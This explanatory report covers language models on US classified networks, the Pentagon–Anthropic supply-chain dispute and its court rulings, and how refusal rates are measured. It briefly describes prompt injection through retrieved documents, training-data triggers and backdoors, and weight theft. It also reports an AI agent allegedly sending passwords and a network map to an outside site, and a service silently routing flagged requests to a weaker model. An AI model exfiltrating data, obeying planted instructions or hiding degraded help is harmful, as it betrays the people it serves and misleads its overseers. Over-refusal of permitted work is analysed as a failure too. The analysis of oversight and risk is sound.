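# Language models in secure and classified environments: predictability, reverse-engineering and unauthorised use

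## Language models on classified networks: how they run and what can go wrong

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them over the internet. Since 2024 the US government has also run some of them on classified networks, which carry secret information and have no link to the public internet. Anthropic says the uses include strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment.

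Mistakes can do more harm on classified networks. An office worker who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can usually check it elsewhere, but an intelligence analyst who gets a bad answer, or a refusal, during a fast-moving operation may not have time. Engineers cannot predict a model's behaviour by reading its code, as they more or less can with ordinary software, so they test it on examples and hope that the tests resemble the work. The model and the data around it are also worth stealing.

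Much of the public record concerns the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department.

### Classification and Impact Levels

The United States has three levels of classification, which an executive order defines by the harm that disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. To read a document, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a reason connected with their job, known as the need to know.

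The Defense Department sorts cloud services on a separate scale of Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's networking, sets out the scale in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). A service's level depends on how sensitive its information is and how much harm would result if someone read it, altered it or made it unavailable.

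| Impact Level | What a cloud service at this level may hold |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity; users connect over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy restricts |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified data from national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret; users connect over SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret material |

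The guide only goes up to Secret and refers anything above that to other policies. But Pentagon announcements also mention an "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. An outsider therefore can't use the guide to find out what a company must do to qualify for IL7.

At IL6, the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use and separate it from the provider's other business. DISA still expects the IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one, which implies that a flaw in the commercial version will often exist in the IL6 version too.

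An Impact Level describes the environment where a model runs. The baseline at IL5 and IL6 requires high confidentiality and high integrity, and the customer has to write any special availability requirement into the contract. None of this measures whether a model's answers are true, or whether it answers at all. DISA approves the cloud service, and an official on the customer's side then accepts the remaining risk of the particular system built on it. If anyone judges the model's behaviour, it has to be during that second approval.

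### One request, step by step

In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom describes a hypothetical in which someone asks an AI system which military units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. Suppose an officer types this question at a terminal on SIPRNet.

The system first identifies the user. On GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose AI platform for unclassified work, users identify themselves with a Common Access Card, the department's smart identity card. Classified networks have their own credentials. Software then looks up which collections of documents the officer may open. This check relies on the documents' labels, many of which are wrong. According to Executive Gov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg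 complained of "incorrect classifications" in an October 2026 memo, and an earlier Air Force notice mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. A label that is too high hides a document the officer needs, and one that is too low lets the wrong people read it.

The model's training data doesn't include this month's maintenance schedules, because training ended before anyone wrote them. In a step called retrieval, a search program therefore finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The department is investing heavily in retrieval. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that the department's AI office is working with some 800 data sources, and that officials describe GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to existing data. If the search misses the one report needed to answer the question, the answer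 will probably be wrong, however good the model is.

The question and documents then go to the model server, a machine with many graphics processors inside the secure facility. Software there cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The server also holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model anywhere. The processors combine the tokens with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the whole calculation until the answer is complete. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. It does not change the weights, so the model does not learn from the officer's question.

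In Lee's example, the answer that comes back to the officer's screen may be more sensitive than any of the records the model drew on. The maintenance schedules, supply records, readiness figures and deployment information each had proper protection, but none of them listed the units most likely to be in trouble, as the answer now does. Security officials have long worried that harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. A language model combines them in seconds for any user who thinks to ask, and produces a text that no classification official has seen.

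Finally, the system logs who asked what, what the search fetched and what the model answered. Investigators need these records to trace a leak, and DISA's guide has a section on monitoring users for the department's insider-threat programme. The log also contains the most revealing questions that an agency's staff have asked, so it needs as much protection as the documents.

### What an air gap prevents and what it leaves open

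An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside world. SIPRNet and JWICS, the network for Top Secret material, are both air-gapped, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. An attacker on the internet cannot connect to a model server on such a network, and malicious software that gets inside has no outside connection through which to send data. The company that made the model also cannot monitor the questions users ask, change the model remotely or switch it off.

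The same article, which retells an October 2026 investigation by the magazine *WIRED*, is mainly about an incident on a network without this protection. A contractor at the consulting firm Accenture reportedly connected a personal account of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which has internet access. The agent reportedly ran for about two months with administrator's rights, and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If *WIRED*'s account is right, an air gap would have stopped both the connection to the agent and the transmission, but it would not have addressed the risk posed by the contractor.

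Insiders are the most obvious weakness. An air gap isolates a network from other networks, but it doesn't stop the network's own users from misusing information they are entitled to see, or from carrying it out on a disk or in their heads. DISA lists defence components, other federal agencies and contractors among the users of IL6 services.

Files are another way in, because a classified network needs material from outside to stay useful. Reports, foreign documents and software updates arrive all the time, on physical media or through guarded transfer points. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned in the IBTimes UK article that malicious code could behave normally on an unclassified system and act differently once moved to a classified one. He was describing a possibility, and nobody has reported that it happened here.

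A company trains the model outside the classified network, largely on text from the open internet. An agency then imports it as billions of numbers, called weights, that no reviewer can read the way a programmer reads source code. If someone planted a behaviour during training, that behaviour comes in with the weights. If the agency wants current models, it has to take this risk with every new version.

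### Four senses of predictability

People who ask for a predictable model may mean any of several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

- Repeatability: the same input gives the same output every time. An analyst submits one intercepted message twice and gets the same translation twice.
- Consistency: inputs that mean the same thing lead to the same judgement. Two analysts ask in different words whether a brigade is preparing to move, and get the same assessment.
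- Compliance: the model stays within the rules set for it, neither overstepping them nor refusing permitted work. It summarises a report on bomb-making for a cleared counter-terrorism officer, and declines a search that the rules forbid.
- Stability: behaviour seen in testing persists in use and after the model is replaced or retrained. A model that flagged forged documents well in its March trial still does so in September, after an update.

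Repeatability is the easiest of these to measure, but it is of little use on its own because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Analysts depend more on consistency, because two people rarely phrase a question the same way.

Models can refuse too often as well as too rarely. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security customers and says they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This implies that its ordinary models sometimes refused work that cleared users were entitled to give them. The announcement gives no refusal rates for either group of models, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

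Stability depends on what happens after testing, and the Pentagon's practice at that stage looks weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and they include tools for spotting targets and processing surveillance as well as any language models. Still, the department's guidelines have encouraged such monitoring since 2021.

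Replacing one company's model with another's, as the Pentagon did in 2026, is a harder test of stability than any update. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said users had liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was defending his own department's decision, and neither speed nor popularity shows whether the new models draw the same conclusions as the old ones from the same evidence.

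### What attackers want, and who they are

Which part of the request path an attacker targets depends on what they want. To steal the weights, they need the file on the model server or another copy, perhaps at the company that trained the model. They would then have the whole model and could retrain it to stop refusing requests. An attacker who wants only the model's abilities may not need the weights. If they can ask the model enough questions, they can train a different model on its answers, a method called distillation. They are more likely to try this on the commercial version on the internet, since few people can query the copy behind the air gap.

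The data is in more places than the weights are: the document store, the question, the server's memory, the answer and the log. If an agency has trained a model on its own secret documents, the weights may also contain some text from those documents.

An attacker may be able to control a model's answers without stealing anything. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker puts a document where retrieval will find it, containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Another is to tamper with the training data so that a particular input pattern, called a trigger, switches on behaviour the attacker has chosen. Control over the answers may be the worst outcome for an intelligence agency, because a slightly altered assessment looks like any other.

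An air gap defends well against outsiders but poorly against insiders, suppliers and states. Outsiders have no account, so they must work through public interfaces or through material that somebody else will carry in. At the unclassified level, for example, Google's Gemini models on GenAI.mil check their answers against stored Google search results by default, and some service members worry that this could corrupt the output, as BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports. Insiders already have an account and clearance. Suppliers include the model's maker, the cloud company and the contractors who join the parts together, and some of them handle the model before any government tester does. States have the money and patience to use all these routes, by hacking from outside, recruiting an employee or pressuring a company.

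### Deployment from 2024 to December 2026

The first well-known case came in May 2024, when Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. That November, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that Anthropic's model Claude would run within Palantir's software at IL6. Claude became part of Maven, the military's Palantir-built system for intelligence and targeting, and Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

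Google followed in May 2025, when its air-gapped cloud and a self-contained appliance received IL6 authorisation, according to the company's announcement (Palmer, 2025). In June Anthropic introduced Claude Gov and said agencies at the highest level of national security were already using it. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 to more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The platform ran at IL5, so it could not handle classified material.

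Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Two courts have since disagreed about that decision, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Michael later said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model.

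The replacement came on 1 May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that are to deploy their technology at both IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense found that some of the companies were still settling details, and the department did not say when the models would be available. Availability can lag an announcement by months. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, and it arrived on 31 August, together with Grok and still at IL5.

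As of December 2026, commercial models are in regular use on American classified networks. Michael said in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of that month. He said all of Maven had moved months before, and he named ChatGPT and Grok as the replacements there.

GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by July, but it is less clear whether it runs on classified networks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) cites a report that the platform already operates at IL6 and IL7, but also quotes Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, as still looking at a move to higher classification levels. The August additions were at IL5. The reported levels probably come from confusing the platform with the May agreements, which cover networks.

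The Pentagon may still be using Claude for some purposes. On 20 November the television channel CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using it at all. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the reply, "Not for sort of war activities", and reports that Michael also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses.

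## Claude Gov in US military systems: who can test, change or stop a deployed model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached two federal courts, where both sides had to explain how a commercial model works once it is inside military systems. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. A judge can grant summary judgment, a decision without a trial, only if the facts that matter are undisputed, so Lin had to identify which facts the government contested and which it did not.

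Most of the technical detail comes from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public-sector business. Their account is probably right, though it rests on testimony rather than inspection. They had an interest in presenting the company as harmless, but the Pentagon, which runs the systems they described and had strong reason to correct them, offered no evidence against their account. In their own brief, the Pentagon's lawyers relied on the executives' description of how it tests models.

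### What Anthropic hands over

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and after that Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model is static, meaning its weights do not change with use.

Anthropic uses three safeguards with commercial customers. It trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the detection software is reduced to a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or affect how the model behaves. The scores are therefore useful only if someone on the government's side reads them and acts.

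The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those two prohibitions caused the dispute. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the policy and no direct view of what the military does with the model, so it relied on the military to comply and would not have known of a violation unless somebody told it.

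Limits that Anthropic trains into a model, by contrast, are part of its weights, so they remain even when the model runs behind an air gap. Judge Gregory Katsas began with these limits in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the September 2026 opinion of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. He noted that Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm. Anthropic does not dispute either point. The two courts largely agreed about the technology, but Lin gave more weight to the paper limits and Katsas to the trained ones.

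### How a new version gets in

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot send a patch that changes only part of Claude, as a supplier can with ordinary software. The company must train a new model, which then completely replaces the old one.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and evaluations on each new model before anyone may use it in operations. The evaluators write prompts that mimic real tasks, then compare the answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic answers questions and responds to requests but does not run or supervise this work. The Pentagon decides whether and when to deploy the model.

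The supplier does not test its own model, which is a real strength of the arrangement. However, testing by example can miss rare failures. If a model wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests of some kind, testers need about 3,000 prompts of that kind for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrongful refusal, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Military work includes many kinds of request, and some of the most important are rare. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, which would be false if someone had deliberately planted a behaviour to appear only in unusual conditions.

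The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 Claude was authorised for work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. The usage restrictions were in force throughout. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

### The Michael memorandum

The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he was having the company designated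 a supply chain risk.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, set out the technical case afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Michael's claims had very different results in court.

His most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Neither the memorandum nor the rest of the Pentagon's file describes any technical means of doing so. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn statement on 17 March, calling such interference "reasonably likely", but his second statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By summary judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". Lin treated this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded.

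Anthropic took the same position in Washington, where its lawyers told the appeals court in April that the company has no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). According to Freedom Bunker, which cites CNBC, the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. This is consistent with Anthropic's account but does not prove it, since a company might have a switch and choose not to use it. However, the Pentagon was in the best position to find a switch, and it did not produce one in court.

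Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. This is wrong for a deployed version, because Anthropic cannot introduce anything into it and the weights cannot degrade by themselves. People sometimes use the same word for a milder problem, in which the weights stay fixed but circumstances change. Officers ask about new weapons and new places, and the document store fills with new material, so a model that did well on the tests in March may do worse on the work in September. That is a good reason to keep testing after deployment, but the problem does not depend on who the supplier is, and a hostile supplier could not cause it from outside.

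The claim about hidden biases and backdoors lasted longest. The government finally argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version before delivering it, and that the Pentagon might not notice because nobody can read the model's workings. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The Pentagon had also audited the existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and did not claim to have found any. It conceded that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Only trust therefore set Anthropic apart, and the distrust rested largely on what the company had said in public.

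Lin's legal reasoning is convincing, because the government had to show why its own tests would miss a poisoned model and didn't try. But its failure to do so doesn't mean the tests would catch one. Michael's worry about opaque models is fair, and it applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic.

His last technical claim was that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The call would only have settled whether the contract allowed the use, and would not have changed whether the model on the server answered or refused. A commander would still understandably dislike having to call a supplier in an emergency.

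In a second incident, which added to the Pentagon's concern, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Based on press reports that Anthropic put before the court, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January; the contractor was Palantir. Michael cited no step Anthropic took to stop the use of Claude, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

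Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly than the court record does. In the November interview that Freedom Bunker reproduces, he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Yet by early 2026 Anthropic was insisting on only two prohibitions. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is friendly to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses the company permitted.

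### Two laws and two rulings

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Hegseth signed two designation letters on the same day, each under a different law, and that Congress requires challenges under the broader law to go straight to the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue twice over the same events.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on Pentagon purchases for national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on technology purchases across the government |
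| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2–1 on 25 September |

In California, Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 for covert acts such as hidden malicious code, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not committing such an act. If the Pentagon disliked the term, it could use its ordinary procurement powers to buy from someone else.

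She also found serious faults in the procedure. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The law requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures, but the file contains no sign that anyone did. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

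On due process, she held that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before acting, because the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of the technology. Anthropic could have refuted the kill switch claim by letter before Hegseth relied on it for the formal designation of 3 March.

Katsas and Neomi Rao, the two judges who formed the majority in Washington, had hinted at their view at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that they suggested the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, might be enough to justify the label.

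The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. One set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model and not Claude Gov. The majority also reasoned that the argument over the Maduro operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Because section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person", the majority did not think a bad motive was necessary. RedState reports that Katsas called the manipulation a certainty, since Anthropic openly shapes what its model will do.

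The majority answered the kill switch argument by considering the next model rather than the deployed one. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the best technical point in either ruling. A static model protects its user from the supplier only until the user needs a newer version, which the supplier will have trained as it chose. At the current rate of improvement, that is perhaps some months.

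But by the majority's reasoning, every company that makes a large model manipulates its product, because they all train their models to refuse some things. The Pentagon could presumably call any of them a supply chain risk once it disliked a refusal. The obvious safeguard against an unwelcome new version is testing before deployment, which the Pentagon already does. An openly trained refusal should also be among the easier things for testers to find, since the supplier can tell them where to look.

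The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But they give conflicting accounts of why Hegseth acted as he did that week. Lin found that the government would not have taken these steps if Anthropic had kept quiet, while the majority found that Hegseth excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Neither finding binds the other court, because the judges reviewed different legal acts.

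The majority's version is hard to reconcile with the government's arguments in California, where its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the clause would not have removed the risk.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the Washington panel, read section 4713 more narrowly. Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, she took it to mean subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the section to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on how customers use its product. She also reasoned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

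Henderson's distinction between announced refusals and concealed behaviour is useful to anyone designing these systems. A purchaser can test for an announced refusal, plan around it or buy a different model, but has no such chance with a concealed behaviour. The majority used one word for both, so current law gives suppliers less reason to announce their restrictions than it would if it separated the two.

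Anthropic asked the court on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority had read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which Anthropic says turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor. Anthropic also objects to the lack of advance notice and raises due process and retaliation for speech. The majority had held that any failure to give notice did no harm, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and Hegseth turned it down in June.

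Seventeen former national security officials, including former intelligence director Avril Haines, supported the petition a week later. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they argued the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. They also warned that companies will hesitate to build safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

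*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the full court to deny rehearing, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, no decision on the petition has been reported.

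Under the exclusion, which is still in force, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department. The court ruling does not bar Anthropic's products from the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Repairing a model that its maker cannot see

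If Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model to sabotage it, as the facts that defeated the kill switch claim indicate, it also cannot reach the model to fix problems.

Suppose a version of Claude Gov misreads one kind of supply report and counts vehicles under repair as ready for use. On the commercial service, Anthropic might notice a pattern across many customers, and it could change its safeguards or put a different model behind the same web address. On a classified network, a user has to notice the error first. The Pentagon then has to describe it to Anthropic, possibly without showing the documents that caused it. Anthropic's clearance may let some of its employees see more than an ordinary supplier could, but only if the Pentagon agrees. Anthropic must then reproduce the error, train a new model and deliver it. The cloud providers and the Pentagon must test the new model from scratch,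 because the fix may have made it worse at something else.

Until the new version arrives, the Pentagon has to handle any fault itself. It can warn users, rewrite the standing instructions that go in with each question, block the affected task, return to an earlier version or turn the model off. Choosing between these options requires people on the government's side who understand the model well enough. The monitor only records risk scores, and a wrong count of vehicles would be unlikely to raise one. The doubts about monitoring that the Government Accountability Office found on some military AI projects therefore matter more here than they would for a service that the supplier also monitors.

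Isolation keeps the model's weights fixed between updates, so officers use the same weights that the testers approved. Most users of a commercial chatbot can't be sure of that. The model changes all at once, on a date the Pentagon picks. The Pentagon can therefore run the old version beside the new one for a while and compare their answers on real work, though this requires extra hardware.

### Moving to other suppliers' models

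On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked the measures Anthropic challenged in California but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In April the Washington judges declined to suspend the other designation while they considered it.

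OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Even so, according to Michael's September figures, about a tenth of the classified work missed the deadline.

If every new version of Claude needed a full evaluation, a model from another company needs at least as much. Evaluators can reuse their test prompts and compare the new model's answers with Claude's past ones, but they cannot carry over the results, because ChatGPT and Grok will make different mistakes from Claude and refuse different requests. The standing instructions that engineers wrote for Claude may work badly with another model, and so may the software that passes documents in and takes answers out. Two models with the same average score can also fail on different questions, so an analyst who has learned where Claude tends to go wrong has to learn where the new model does.

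Contractors had the same problem in their own products. Trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that some of their members would have to re-engineer what they sell to the government, and that companies had no clear guidance for products containing work that Claude had helped to produce. Finding all of these uses may also have been difficult. The Washington majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow, costly and uncertain. That suggests the Pentagon had no complete list of the systems that used the model, which testers would need to recheck them all.

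The Maven move was the most sensitive of these because Maven has a role in targeting. If the move was complete months before September, as Michael said, the Pentagon chose, tested and installed ChatGPT and Grok in Maven in well under six months, unless the Pentagon had started before the March order.

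## The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

On 6 February 2026, three weeks before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI and the government signed an agreement to expand OpenAI's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million over two years. The expanded version, numbered P00003, lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must test and refine, and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept published the wording in September in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), after suing for the papers under the Freedom of Information Act.

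### The disputed text

Both parties deny that the clause is in force. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft, but that the company rejected it and never agreed to it, and that the signed agreement leaves it out. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would not cover a version signed on 6 February and replaced three weeks later.

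The draft explanation is plausible, but the government has handled it badly. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI's agreement of 27 February for classified networks has a section on Mission Models under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text. Releasing either that text or the matching passage in the final contract would probably settle the matter.

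Whichever account is right, the Pentagon did ask for fewer refusals. OpenAI's denial presupposes the request, and The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that it appears in two documents. What the request meant is much less clear. The text doesn't specify a number, a test or the kinds of requests the model should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks it probably means few or no safeguards. It could also mean a model that does all the permitted work and still declines a short list of things.

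### How a model learns to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse requests. If someone asks it for a bomb recipe, it continues with whatever text is likely to come next. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on example conversations, some of which contain refusals. After that, people, or another model working from written principles, choose the better of two answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make answers like the chosen one more probable.

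Some inputs make the finished model likely to produce the opening words of a refusal. It contains no list of banned topics that an engineer could edit. Because the software picks each token partly by chance, it may refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next.

The model also receives only text, so it cannot check a user's credentials. An intercepted conversation about a killing may closely resemble the requests that its developer trained it to decline. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Refusing is sensible when a member of the public asks, but a military targeting officer might have a lawful reason to ask.

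To reduce such refusals, a developer can fine-tune the model on examples in which a cleared analyst makes this kind of request and gets a full answer. The training data also needs examples in which refusing is still correct, or the model may learn to comply with every request.

### Measuring the refusal rate

A refusal rate is the share of a defined set of requests that a model declines. Testers write the requests, run each one, preferably several times, and have a person or another model label each answer as a refusal or not. Labelling is difficult because some answers cover part of the request and omit the rest without saying so.

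A model can also fail by giving bad help without refusing, and a count of refusals would miss this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's commercial service for a time passed some flagged requests to a less capable model without telling the user, and only began showing the switch in June. Emil Michael has a similar worry about Claude. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he said the values built into it could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor".

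The choice of requests matters even more. Suppose testers write 1,000 requests like those intelligence analysts make. The rules permit 950 of them and forbid 50, such as searches of Americans' records without legal authority. The developer then retrains the model to refuse less.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests refused (of 950) | 57 (6%) | 19 (2%) |
| Forbidden requests answered (of 50) | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) |
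| Overall refusal rate | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| Overall rate if half the requests were forbidden | 48% | 21% |

The retrained model wrongly refuses 38 fewer requests, but it also answers 25 more that it should have declined. Both changes lower the overall refusal rate, so by that measure the model is greatly improved. A perfect model would refuse only the 50 forbidden requests, a rate of 5 per cent, and the retrained model's rate is below that. A buyer who asks for a "minimal" rate, with no separate limit on forbidden answers, is asking the supplier for a model like this one.

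The last row of the table applies the same two error rates to a test with 500 permitted and 500 forbidden requests. The same original model now refuses nearly half of the requests. If two suppliers quote the Pentagon refusal rates from their own tests, the difference may therefore reflect the tests more than the models. Small groups of requests add to the uncertainty. If a model gets 5 out of 50 requests wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 3 and 22 per cent.

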